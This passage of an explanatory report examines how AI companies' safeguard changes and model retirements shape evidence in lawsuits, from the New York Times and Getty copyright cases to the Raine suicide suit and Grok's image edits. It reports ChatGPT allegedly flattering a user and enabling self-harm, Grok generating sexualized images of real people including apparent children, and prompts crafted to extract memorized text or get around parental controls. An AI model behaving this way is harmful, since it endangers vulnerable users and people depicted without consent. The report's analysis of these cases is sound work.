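Both sides also tested what the models could repeat. OpenAI's expert asked about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in more than 68,000 answers. He then chose 19 articles, one from each news outlet in the case, and sent more than 9,400 prompts designed to force the models to repeat them. On average, the models reproduced 2.3% of an article's content.

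Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis used far more prompts, over 250 million. According to OpenAI, they used models that the public can't access and settings available only through the API. They obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of their clients' articles and, on average, less than 4.4% of the text of each. OpenAI calls these attempts extreme. It contrasts the results with the Google Books lawsuit, in which the plaintiffs' experts extracted 16% of the text and Google still won, PPC Land reports. But the Times alone is suing over about 6 million articles, so just under 2.6% could still be well over 100,000 articles.

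The authors' expert sent more than 5.3 million prompts, most of which gave the model a passage from a book and told it to continue word for word. The longest result was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*. OpenAI points out that this is only 0.62% of the book. It is also about fifteen times as long as the longest book passage that OpenAI's expert found in users' conversations.

It makes sense for plaintiffs to test unreleased models and the API if they suspect that a filter is hiding what a model has memorized. A test that avoids the filter can show what the model still contains, but not what users received. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue that parties and courts misunderstand one another because they mean different things by "memorization". In this case, the publishers can be right that the models contain a lot of their text, and OpenAI can also be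 right that ChatGPT rarely showed it to anyone.

### The motions for summary judgment

On 4 September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers asked Judge Sidney Stein for summary judgment, and the authors' motion reached the docket the next day. The main question is fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. OpenAI says training is fair use because it turns articles into a tool that writes new text, and it cites the low rates as evidence that ChatGPT does not replace the originals. The publishers argue that the answers do substitute for their work, according to MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026). The authors, filing as Class Plaintiffs (2026), say OpenAI's models reproduce their text to users. The US Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle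 heats up* (2026).

In this motion, the publishers ask Stein to hold Microsoft, but not yet OpenAI, liable for what ChatGPT wrote. They argue that the claim against OpenAI is not ready to be decided until the court rules on their July motion, in which they ask it to find that ChatGPT's logs contain, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" copying of their work. If the court agrees, OpenAI could not argue otherwise, and its figure of 24 in 20 million might never reach a jury.

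The publishers filed their opposition to the fair use motions in October (Law360, *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*). Stein had not ruled by 2 November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*), and OpenAI's timeline of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, listed no decision in late November. If any claims survive, a trial could follow in 2027.

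## Other copyright suits: filters, blocked prompts and older versions

In the newspapers' case against OpenAI, nobody outside the company knows exactly when it turned on the filter. Four other copyright disputes show more clearly how a change to the system affected the claim.

| Dispute | What changed | Who chose the version tested | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concord v. Anthropic | Safeguards against song lyrics | The publishers, before suing | Settled one request for an early injunction |
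| Getty Images v. Stability AI, copied images | Stability blocked the prompts | Getty | Getty dropped the claim |
| Getty Images v. Stability AI, watermarks | Cleaner training data in later versions | A court order listed the versions | Narrowed to the older versions |
| Doe v. GitHub | Near copies in place of exact ones, allegedly | The programmers | One claim failed, another continued |
| GEMA v. OpenAI | OpenAI moved ChatGPT to newer models | GEMA | Intact |

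### An agreement to keep Claude's safeguards

Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, on 18 October 2023. They listed 500 songs whose lyrics they said Anthropic had copied. According to their complaint, Claude gave the lyrics to Katy Perry's "Roar" when asked for them, and answered a request for a new song about the death of Buddy Holly with lines from Don McLean's "American Pie". A month later the publishers asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case is in progress.

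*What Anthropic’s deal with music publishers does and doesn’t do* recounts that the publishers first asked the court to make Anthropic "implement effective guardrails" against lyrics. By August 2024 they wanted Anthropic to "maintain its already-implemented guardrails", which suggests that it had added or strengthened safeguards in the meantime. Anthropic denies infringing and says it had safeguards before the dispute began, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Reaches Agreement With Music Publishers Over AI Copyright Dispute*. It could have had safeguards before the dispute and still have strengthened them later, if the early ones let some lyrics through.

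ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties agree to stipulation Anthropic maintains “already implemented Guardrails”* (2024) reported that Judge Eumi Lee strongly recommended at a November 2024 hearing that the two sides settle this part of the dispute themselves. They did, and she approved the agreement on 2 January 2025. Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), Anthropic must keep its safeguards on existing models and apply consistent ones to new models. It can change them as long as this does not "materially diminish the efficacy" of the safeguards. If the publishers find lyrics getting through, they can notify Anthropic, which must investigate and then either explain when and how it will deal with the problem or state plainly that it won't. The publishers can also go back to the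 judge.

The agreement does not say how to measure efficacy. Suppose Claude gave out lyrics in 1 in 1,000 requests in January 2025, and a later model did so in 3 in 1,000. The publishers could complain that the rate had tripled, but only if somebody had measured the January rate while that model was still available. They would need about 8,000 requests to each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The agreement does not require Anthropic to run this test or to keep the January 2025 system for comparison.

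The agreement removed Claude's answers from the injunction dispute. When Lee denied the rest of the publishers' motion in March 2025, she considered only the use of lyrics in training, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). Universal told Music Business Worldwide that the agreement was "effectively acknowledging the merits" of the claims about Claude's answers (*Universal Music, Concord Music, ABKCO welcome court-approved guardrails in Anthropic AI dispute*). That is hard to reconcile with the agreement itself, which both sides signed and which states that nothing in it is an admission of fault.

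The publishers could still seek damages for earlier answers, but they had trouble showing what Claude's users had received. On 26 March 2025, Lee dismissed their claims that Anthropic was responsible for its users' copying. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Nixes Most of Music Publishers’ AI Copyright Suit* (2025) reported that the publishers had not established that users infringed or that Anthropic knew about it. Lee allowed them to revise the claims, and in October 2025 she let the new version go forward.

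Anthropic's records contain the best evidence of the answers users received. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce a sample of 5 million prompts and their answers.

### Blocked prompts in the Getty case

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London in January 2023. Stability's Stable Diffusion generates pictures from written prompts and was trained partly on images from Getty's websites. Getty claimed, among other things, that some of the generated pictures copied its photographs.

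Getty dropped this claim shortly before closing arguments in June 2025. The judge, Joanna Smith, explained in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) that Stability had blocked the prompts Getty said had produced the copies, so Getty had already obtained most of what a court could have ordered. Stability blocked the prompts after the suit began, according to Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm.

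The block may not have been the only reason Getty dropped the claim. In a second ruling that December, the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Smith quoted a June letter that attributed the decision to "the impact of oral evidence". Getty wanted the claim recorded as discontinued. Smith dismissed it instead, because Getty had pursued it through the whole trial at vast expense, but she made the order state that Getty had abandoned it. Nobody can therefore cite the case as a ruling on whether the pictures infringed copyright. Mishcon de Reya points out that the question remains open in Britain and that another rights holder may have more reason to press it.

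Blocking a prompt is also less effective for Stable Diffusion than for most chatbots because, as with Google's Gemma, anyone could download the weights of several versions. Stability could refuse prompts sent through its DreamStudio website and its API, where it ran the model on its own computers, but the same prompts would presumably still work on downloaded copies.

### Watermarks and model versions

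Getty did take a trademark claim to judgment. The preview images on its websites carry a grey "Getty Images" or "iStock" watermark, and Stable Diffusion sometimes generated new images with a version of it. Experts on both sides agreed that this happened because the model had trained on many different images with the same mark, and had memorized the mark without necessarily memorizing any of the pictures.

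The two sides agreed that Getty had to prove its case separately for each version of the model, because Stability had not trained them all on the same images. For each one, Getty needed to show that at least one picture made in the United Kingdom probably carried a Getty watermark, and at least one an iStock watermark. That sounds easy for a product with millions of users. Getty managed only part of it:

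| Version | Released | Getty watermark | iStock watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 1.4 | August 2022 | Proved | Proved |
| 2.0 and 2.1 | November and December 2022 | Proved | Not proved |
| XL | Mid-2023 | Not proved | Not proved |
| 1.6 | November 2023 | Not proved | Not proved |

Getty had collected 26 watermarked pictures made by members of the public, but only six came with an identified version. Smith used dates to narrow down the version for some of the others. She accepted that a user who posted four pictures on Reddit on 27 August 2022 had made them with some version from 1.1 to 1.4, because nothing later was available. She refused to guess the version for a picture from 28 January 2023, because several more had been released by then. She also rejected a picture from August 2022 because the person who sent it to Getty had mentioned two rival image generators as well as Stable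 Diffusion.

The only example for version XL that seemed to come from the public actually came from Stability. It was dated 4 March 2023, more than a month before XL's first public release, and a Stability employee had shared it in an internal chat about how to remove watermarked images from the training data. Smith found that the picture came from an unfinished model and was not evidence about the weights that Stability later released.

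These chats helped Stability overall. They showed that employees saw watermarks as a reason to delay the launch of XL and were cleaning the data. Together with the lack of later complaints, this persuaded Smith that the fix had worked. The lawsuit, which Getty had filed only weeks before the chats, may not have prompted the fix, because Stability had already partly addressed the problem. Version 1.2, released five months before the suit, was trained on data filtered to remove images that were probably watermarked. In March 2023 one employee worried about being "slammed by folks" over watermarks, which suggests more concern about customers than about the court.

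### Test images and missing users

Getty's lawyers and its expert, Hany Farid, also ran their own prompts. These included captions copied from Getty's website, captions that ChatGPT had reworded, text written in the style of a caption, and a few short phrases ending in "news photo" or beginning with "vector art". The prompts produced watermarks on versions 1.2 to 2.1. About 2,600 attempts on XL and 1.6 produced none, although a separate experiment for the dropped claim had produced one from XL and three from 1.6.

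Farid and Stability's expert, Thomas Brox, agreed that such tests could prove only that a watermark was possible. Farid accepted that using Getty's captions made watermarks more likely, because the model had trained on Getty's images. Smith therefore asked whether real users typed prompts like these. Stability had sampled 10,000 prompts from its customers on three days in 2025, using a procedure Getty had agreed to. Only one, "a flower in the middle of the desert", matched five or more words of a Getty caption, and anybody might write that phrase. Customers of Getty's own image generator copied captions about 15 times as often.

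Smith disregarded most of the test images for this reason. She kept those made with "news photo" and "vector art", because there was evidence that members of the public had used both phrases. Those images were enough for the older versions, especially since Stability had conceded that watermarks from versions 1.1 to 1.4 were "non-trivial". They didn't help with XL or 1.6, where neither phrase had produced a watermark.

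Stability's tests were not a much better guide to how often watermarks appeared. The company took 1,000 prompts that users had written for an early version, requested 4,000 pictures from each of four versions and found no watermarks. But one of the four was version 1.4, which did produce them for real users. If the pictures were independent, finding none in 4,000 would still be consistent with a rate of up to about 0.075%. DreamStudio's users had made 170 million pictures by October 2022, and at that rate around 127,000 of them would have had watermarks. Both experts thought the test gave very little information about the true rate.

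The pictures that DreamStudio users had generated would have been much better evidence. In June 2024, Stability's lawyers wrote that the company held more than 243 million of them, that transferring them would take 472 hours and that storing them would be extremely expensive. Getty's lawyers gave up their request for the pictures. Getty later argued that it would have approached disclosure differently if Stability had openly denied that users were getting watermarks. Smith was unsympathetic, because Getty had the burden of proof and could at least have sampled the collection.

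Copying a random sample would have been much faster. At the speed Stability's lawyers gave, a million pictures would take about two hours. If 1 in 10,000 had a watermark, the sample would contain about 100 of them. Getty would still have had to match those pictures to model versions and to users in the United Kingdom, and whether it could do so would depend on what else Stability had recorded.

Getty argued that a lack of complaints about XL and 1.6 was to be expected, because people throw away a bad picture and make another. Smith accepted that they usually do. But people had complained on Reddit about the earlier versions, and Getty's staff and lawyers had searched there and elsewhere and found no complaints about the later ones. She also gave limited weight to messages the public had sent to Getty, because Getty had blacked out the senders' names and called none of them as witnesses.

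Smith called her findings for Getty "historic and extremely limited in scope". She based them on a handful of specific pictures and could not say how many similar ones users had made. She refused extra damages partly because she could not find that the infringement was widespread or had continued after version 2. By December 2025 Stability had retired all the relevant versions and given the court a formal promise about its future conduct.

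Smith refused Stability permission to appeal the trademark findings. She let Getty appeal her rejection of a different claim, that the model itself is an "infringing copy" of its photographs under British law. She had rejected that claim because the model does not store or reproduce the photographs. Getty took it to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal does not revive the claim about copied pictures, so it won't settle whether blocking the prompts would have been enough to answer that claim.

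### Near copies of computer code

Anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in the US in November 2022 over the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. They had published their code under licences that required anyone reusing it to keep the author's name and the licence terms. Their legal claim depended on how exact the copies were. In 2023 they added an allegation that the companies had adjusted Copilot to return slight variations of its training code to avoid accusations of exact copying.

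This matters because a US law forbids removing "copyright management information", such as an author's name, from a work. GitHub argued that the law applies only to identical copies. On this view, if Copilot writes a similar function with different variable names, it hasn't removed the author's name, because the new text never carried it. The judge, Jon Tigar, agreed that the copies had to be identical. He dismissed the claim in January 2024 with permission to amend it, then dismissed it permanently that June. The claim that the companies had broken the licences continued, and Tigar let the programmers appeal the question of identical copies.

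If the allegation is true, a fairly superficial change would have defeated the claim for every later suggestion. Ordinary copyright infringement is harder to avoid because it also covers substantially similar copies, but the programmers had not sued for it. To meet Tigar's test, they would have needed exact copies of their own code, ideally from before any adjustment. Copilot's optional filter against matching code, which GitHub introduced some months before the suit, would have made those copies harder to collect.

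### Song lyrics in a German court

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, needed only simple prompts to gather evidence for its Munich suit against OpenAI over nine well-known songs. It asked ChatGPT for the lyrics, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and received recognizable versions. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. The judges compared the answers with the original lyrics and concluded that the models must have memorized them, because the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

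OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts and that users are responsible for what they prompt. The court rejected both arguments and held OpenAI responsible for the answers because the prompts were so simple. Getty's use of captions as prompts had failed in London because hardly anybody would type them, whereas asking for song lyrics is ordinary.

OpenAI had moved ChatGPT to newer models by the time of the ruling, but under German law that does not normally defeat a claim for an injunction. Once a claimant proves an infringement, the court presumes that the defendant may repeat it. Stopping does not usually rebut that presumption, so the defendant has to sign a binding promise to pay a penalty if it infringes again. A saved answer from an identified version can therefore support an injunction long after the product has changed.

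The Munich court also held that the memorized lyrics inside the models were unlawful copies. An output filter would not fix that, because it does not change the weights. Smith had reached nearly the opposite result in London a week earlier, but the facts differed, because Getty accepted that Stable Diffusion did not contain copies of its photographs. The Munich judgment was not final when the court issued it, and OpenAI could appeal.

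## Injury suits: new safeguards and withdrawn models

Getty could not find enough pictures made by real users, and the newspapers had to fight to get other people's ChatGPT conversations. Families who sue over a user's death or breakdown usually already have the conversations, on the user's phone or in their account. The dispute is mostly about whether the company designed and tested the chatbot properly and warned people about it, which depends on how the product worked at the time.

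Matthew and Maria Raine are suing OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) describes two ways to show that a design is defective in California. A plaintiff can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the dangers of the design outweighed its benefits. The second lends itself to comparison with a safer design, most directly by running the old chatbot with and without the safeguard it lacked.

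### When the safeguards arrived

Megan Garcia filed the first such suit in the US. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after long conversations on Character.AI, a service where users chat with invented characters. The Raines filed the first such suit against OpenAI ten months later.

| | Garcia v. Character Technologies | Raine v. OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 28 February 2024 | 11 April 2025 |
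| Suit | 22 October 2024 | 26 August 2025 |
| Safety announcement | Same day as the suit | Same day as the suit |
| Parental controls | March 2025 | September 2025 |
| Age limits | No open-ended chat for under-18s from late November 2025 | Age prediction in most markets by January 2026 |
| Change of model | Separate version for teenagers, December 2024 | GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 |
| Outcome | Settlement agreed in January 2026 | None reported |

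On the day Garcia sued, Character.AI announced changes meant to reduce how much sensitive material minors see, a clearer reminder that its characters are not real people, and a notice after an hour of chatting. It also said it had removed some characters and that users would lose their chat histories with them. A family that had not yet saved those conversations would then have needed the company's copy.

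The company announced its version for teenagers days after families in Texas also sued. A year later, it barred minors from open-ended chat, citing news reports and questions from regulators.

In a post on 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI promised to strengthen them and to make ChatGPT better at calming conversations with users in crisis. OpenAI also said that GPT-5, released earlier that month, was less prone than GPT-4o to flattery and to encouraging emotional reliance, though work on those changes must have begun before the suit.

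Neither company could have developed its changes in a day. Each may have been working on them already, or may have learned from reporters that a suit was coming. The Raine suit could more plausibly have sped up the parental controls, which OpenAI launched about a month later.

Plaintiffs filed seven more suits over GPT-4o on 6 November 2025, and Judge Stephen Murphy grouped 12 cases in the San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). Other suits came after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. A complaint from April 2026 alleges that the model reinforced a 53-year-old entrepreneur's delusion that he had found a cure for sleep apnea. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in June, concerns a death in July 2025. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits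 that it expected to join the group. Anyone who started preparing a case after the removal could no longer test the model in ChatGPT.

### Why GPT-4o left ChatGPT

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT two weeks later. It said that newer models offered the warmth and creative help that GPT-4o's users had valued, and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It did not mention the lawsuits. The 0.1% figure understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, because OpenAI offered GPT-4o only to paying subscribers.

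OpenAI first removed GPT-4o in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and brought it back after users protested, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts. GPT-5 came out on 7 August, 19 days before the Raines sued. The suits therefore may not explain the later retirement, even though OpenAI announced it a day before the hearing on whether to group the suits and the model left ChatGPT ten days after Murphy's order.

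OpenAI also retired several other models on the same day as GPT-4o, and its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* lists three versions of GPT-5.1 that followed in March. GPT-4o's withdrawal therefore looks like a product decision that OpenAI had made before the suit and then postponed. The lawsuits may still have given the company another reason not to postpone it again.

In October 2025, the Raines complained that OpenAI had neither withdrawn GPT-4o nor restricted minors' access to it. OpenAI could have withdrawn the model without depriving the Raines of evidence, provided it kept a working copy.

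No request or order to keep GPT-4o for trial appears to be public, though someone may still have asked, since lawyers often settle such matters by letter. Murphy's order also paused the 12 cases until a judge was assigned to the whole group. During the pause, the parties had to keep discussing unresolved discovery disputes but could not file motions about them, so the plaintiffs could not have used an ordinary discovery motion to seek a guarantee that OpenAI would preserve GPT-4o. OpenAI has a general duty to preserve evidence even without an order.

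### What experts lose

A log contains one reply to each message, so it can't show how often the chatbot would have given a different one. A jury might judge a design that failed in one crisis out of 10 very differently from one that failed in one out of 10,000.

With the right version, an expert could measure this by rerunning the conversation one reply at a time. The expert would load the log up to a message in which the user described suicidal thoughts, generate 200 new replies, and count the unsafe ones. Replaying the whole conversation would work less well, because once the chatbot's reply differed from the log, the user's next recorded message might no longer make sense as an answer.

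The Raines' main allegation would suit this method. They say that OpenAI weakened its rules on self-harm on 12 February 2025 and that Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, with ten times as many messages containing self-harm language. One person's history can't show whether the increase came from the new rules, his worsening condition, or both.

An expert could send the same messages to the chatbot versions from before and after the change. If 10 of 200 replies were unsafe before the change and 40 of 200 were unsafe after it, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Repeating the test with the later safeguards switched on would give the best available evidence of whether they would have helped.

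OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o under the same name, so the expert would need to know which version to run. The plaintiffs' lawyers oversimplified when they told the court in November 2025 that all eight suits then pending involved "the same version of that product". The overly flattering update of April 2025 came out about two weeks after Adam's death, so it could not have affected him. Alice Carrier died in July, when users had a different version again.

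GPT-4o remained available to developers through the API after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT, but the API is a poor substitute for ChatGPT, which added its own system prompt and, by default, remembered details about the user from earlier conversations. Kirgis and colleagues found GPT-4o far less likely to suggest outside help through the API than on the website, so an expert who used the API could make ChatGPT look much more dangerous than it was.

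Developers could also request the model under the name chatgpt-4o-latest, which followed the version in ChatGPT more closely. According to Context Studios' *Farewell, GPT-4o*, OpenAI planned to end this option on 17 February 2026, four days after the withdrawal. Even before then, an expert using it would have reached the most recent version, not the one that answered Adam Raine.

### What survives

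The conversations are the strongest surviving evidence, and both sides in the Raine case cite counts from them. Fortune reported that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's systems classified 377 messages as self-harm content. In its November 2025 answer to the suit, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it.

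All these counts can be correct. If each referral followed a different flagged message, up to about 270 flagged messages got a reply without a referral. Some of those replies may have been sensible, so someone has to read them to find out.

OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the family's original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that "require more context". OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal. In December, it added that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed. The full transcripts may help OpenAI's case, as the saved conversation did against Walters, but they also let the family look for failures that the first complaint missed.

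A company's own tests can show how a model behaved before anyone sued. When OpenAI published its safety results for GPT-5 in August 2025, it included scores for GPT-4o. The Raines point out that GPT-4o scored 100% for handling requests for self-harm instructions on single-question tests but 73.5% on longer conversations. They argue that OpenAI had approved the model based on the easier test.

The lower score means GPT-4o failed about a quarter of those tests, not a quarter of real users. The longer tests may have used harder requests, so length might not explain the whole gap. Still, the scores are valuable because OpenAI ran the tests itself while it had the model.

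Published rules are another dated record. OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. The Raines trace three stages:

- From July 2022, the guidelines told ChatGPT to refuse requests for inappropriate content, including content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm.
- On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI told the model to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and not "change or quit the conversation".
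- On 12 February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care in risky situations. The model still "must not encourage or enable self-harm".

The quoted words of the 2022 rule cover only content that promotes or depicts self-harm, and a user who says he feels suicidal has not necessarily asked for any. The family reads the rule more broadly, as a ban on any discussion of suicide, and says OpenAI then lifted it to keep users talking. The instruction not to quit the conversation is better evidence for the family, since it could make the chatbot less likely to end an exchange that had become dangerous. But rules show only what OpenAI wanted the model to do, and ChatGPT sometimes broke the one against enabling self-harm, if the log excerpts in the complaint are accurate.

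Release records and employees' testimony can show how carefully a company tested a model. In the Carrier case, the complaint alleges that Sam Altman overruled his safety team and squeezed months of testing into a week. OpenAI told the Washington Post in 2024 that it had not cut corners on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. Internal schedules, test results and emails could settle much of this dispute without anyone running GPT-4o again. The plaintiffs' lawyers expected the first eight cases to need testimony from at least 20 company employees and 15 experts.

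OpenAI must have kept GPT-4o's weights after withdrawing the model from ChatGPT, because it continued to serve the model to developers. It has not said publicly whether it also kept every earlier version, with the system prompts and safety software used with each.

### Arguments over the new safeguards

The Raines amended their complaint in October 2025, partly to criticize OpenAI's response since they sued. They call the parental controls "cosmetic" because parents have to find them and switch them on, and they cite a Washington Post reporter who got around the controls in minutes. They also object that OpenAI never restored its old refusal rule. Besides damages, they want a court order requiring safeguards for minors, so the judge may have to consider how well the current safeguards work.

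Ostrovsky (2025) reported in Time that the amendment also changed the accusation from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages. On 14 October 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns and could now safely relax most of those restrictions. The Raines use this statement against him, arguing that OpenAI had removed the important restriction before Adam died.

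OpenAI says it will keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation" and that it trains ChatGPT to recognize distress and guide people toward real-world help. According to PC Gamer, OpenAI also blames misuse, because its rules forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The rule about safety measures taken after an injury determines whether a jury may hear about the later safeguards.

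State governments have also sued OpenAI over its safety claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, mainly for allegedly presenting harmful products as safe. Florida had filed a similar suit in June, and Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports another from Texas. In these cases, the announcement of a new safeguard can become evidence if the safeguard did less than OpenAI told parents it would. Proving this depends less on rerunning old conversations, because the announcement is public and the safeguard may still be running.

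The Garcia case ended before a jury could consider Character.AI's changes. The judge had let most of the claims proceed and had rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and with families in several other states on undisclosed terms. No suit of this kind had gone to trial by November 2025, when the plaintiffs' lawyers asked the California court to group the ChatGPT cases. No settlement or verdict in the GPT-4o suits appears to be public.

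### Grok's image editing

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users in public on Musk's social network, X. In late December 2025, people began asking it to undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs, and it posted the resulting images as replies. xAI restricted Grok within weeks, and most of the restrictions came before anyone sued.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group examined a sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images, so its estimate for children rests on about 100 pictures, which is enough to show a serious problem but too few to measure it precisely.

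The restrictions and the official responses came close together in January 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | X limits image requests to Grok in replies to paying users; Grok's separate app stays open |
| 12 January | Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opens an investigation into X |
| 14 January | California's attorney general announces an investigation; X says it has blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes, for all users |
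| 15 January | Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sues xAI in New York |
| 23 January | A proposed class action follows in California |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens a formal investigation |

St. Clair alleges that Grok kept making sexualized pictures of her after she complained. xAI sued her in return, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring any claim in Texas. Musk said on 14 January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, and that the company fixed any failure as soon as it found one. xAI introduced the two main restrictions before her suit, so public anger and regulators are more likely causes than litigation. No public evidence suggests that xAI had planned the restrictions before the scandal.

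Reuters tested whether xAI's new safeguards worked. Nine reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualized versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything between the two rounds. If nothing had changed, a drop at least this large would have about an 8% chance of occurring (Fisher's test), so the drop is weak evidence of a further fix.

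The reporters also found that Grok's public account on X was no longer posting such pictures in large numbers, but the chatbot still made them in private. An outsider who watched only the public replies would have concluded that xAI had largely solved the problem.

Because Grok had posted so many pictures publicly, researchers could estimate their number without xAI's logs, which nobody could do for private ChatGPT conversations. Possessing sexual images of children is a crime in both the US and Britain, so the usual advice to save everything doesn't apply to those pictures. A witness can record the web address, the time and the wording of the request, then report the picture to the authorities. Proving later what Grok produced may depend on what the authorities, X and xAI kept.

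## What companies must keep: logs, settings and old models

A company that patches a chatbot can destroy evidence of how the chatbot used to behave, sometimes unintentionally. Once the company has reason to expect a lawsuit, it has a duty to preserve that evidence, but only the information it still holds at that point.

The duty to keep evidence starts at different points in different disputes. The letters Starbuck's lawyers sent Google in the summer of 2025 very likely triggered it. Walters sent OpenAI nothing before he sued, so its duty probably began with his suit, a month after ChatGPT accused him. The New York Times had written to OpenAI by mid-2023 to object to the use of its articles. OpenAI says it was talking with the newspaper in good faith that year and that the suit on 27 December came "without warning". A court could find that OpenAI should have expected a suit sooner, but the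 publishers count the duty from the day the Times sued.

Once the duty to preserve evidence begins, the company's lawyers normally issue a "litigation hold", an instruction to stop routine deletion. For a chatbot, the hold has to reach the engineers who patch it, because an engineer who edits a system prompt can overwrite the only copy of the old one.

### What happens when evidence is lost

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure deals with lost electronic information. A federal judge works through three conditions:

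1. The party should have kept the information, because it expected a lawsuit or was already in one.
2. The information is gone because the party did not take reasonable steps to keep it.
3. Nobody can restore it or replace it from another source.

If all three are met and the loss has hurt the other side, the judge can order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure the harm, such as barring the careless party from using related evidence. Harsher remedies require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information, and even extreme carelessness is not enough. With that finding, the judge can presume that the lost material was unfavorable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the whole case against that party. In the federal appeals circuit that covers New York, the opponent only has to show that the party more likely than not acted with that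 intent.

A party that disobeys a court order can also be sanctioned under Rule 37(b), which lets a judge treat disputed facts as proved, or exclude evidence, without finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of evidence. A specific order to keep something therefore protects a plaintiff better than the general duty to preserve evidence. Both rules apply only in federal court. Starbuck's suit against Google and the coordinated GPT-4o cases are in state courts, which have their own rules on lost evidence.

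Logs, weights, system prompts, filter lists and release records are all stored files, so Rule 37(e) covers them. A chatbot's live behavior results from those parts running together and isn't itself a file, so the way to preserve it is to keep the parts. No published ruling appears to require a company to leave an old chatbot running for the public.

If a user saved the whole conversation, that copy may replace the company's missing log. Rerunning the old model is a poor substitute for the log, because a new answer proves only what the chatbot could have written, not what a particular person read.

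### The order to keep every conversation

The longest fight over these duties concerns ChatGPT's logs in the Times case. On 23 January 2024, four weeks after suing, the Times wrote to remind OpenAI to keep records of users' requests and the models' output. OpenAI kept most ChatGPT conversations by default and compressed older ones for long-term storage. But it continued to purge conversations within 30 days if users deleted them or held them in "Temporary Chat" mode, and it kept conversations from its API for only 30 days.

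A year later the news publishers asked Judge Wang to order OpenAI to preserve its logs. OpenAI replied that it had no existing way to pick out the conversations that referred to the publishers' articles. At a hearing on 22 January 2025, Wang refused to order "wholesale preservation" but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI had still not told her whether it would do this without an order, and the publishers had given her figures suggesting the deletions were substantial. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate", from then on, all the output logs it would otherwise delete.

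OpenAI objected that the missing conversations could hardly matter because it already had tens of billions of others. That is true only if the deleted conversations resemble the ones it kept. Wang's second *Order* (2025), issued three days after the first, quotes a hypothetical she had raised in January, in which a user finds a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the chats.

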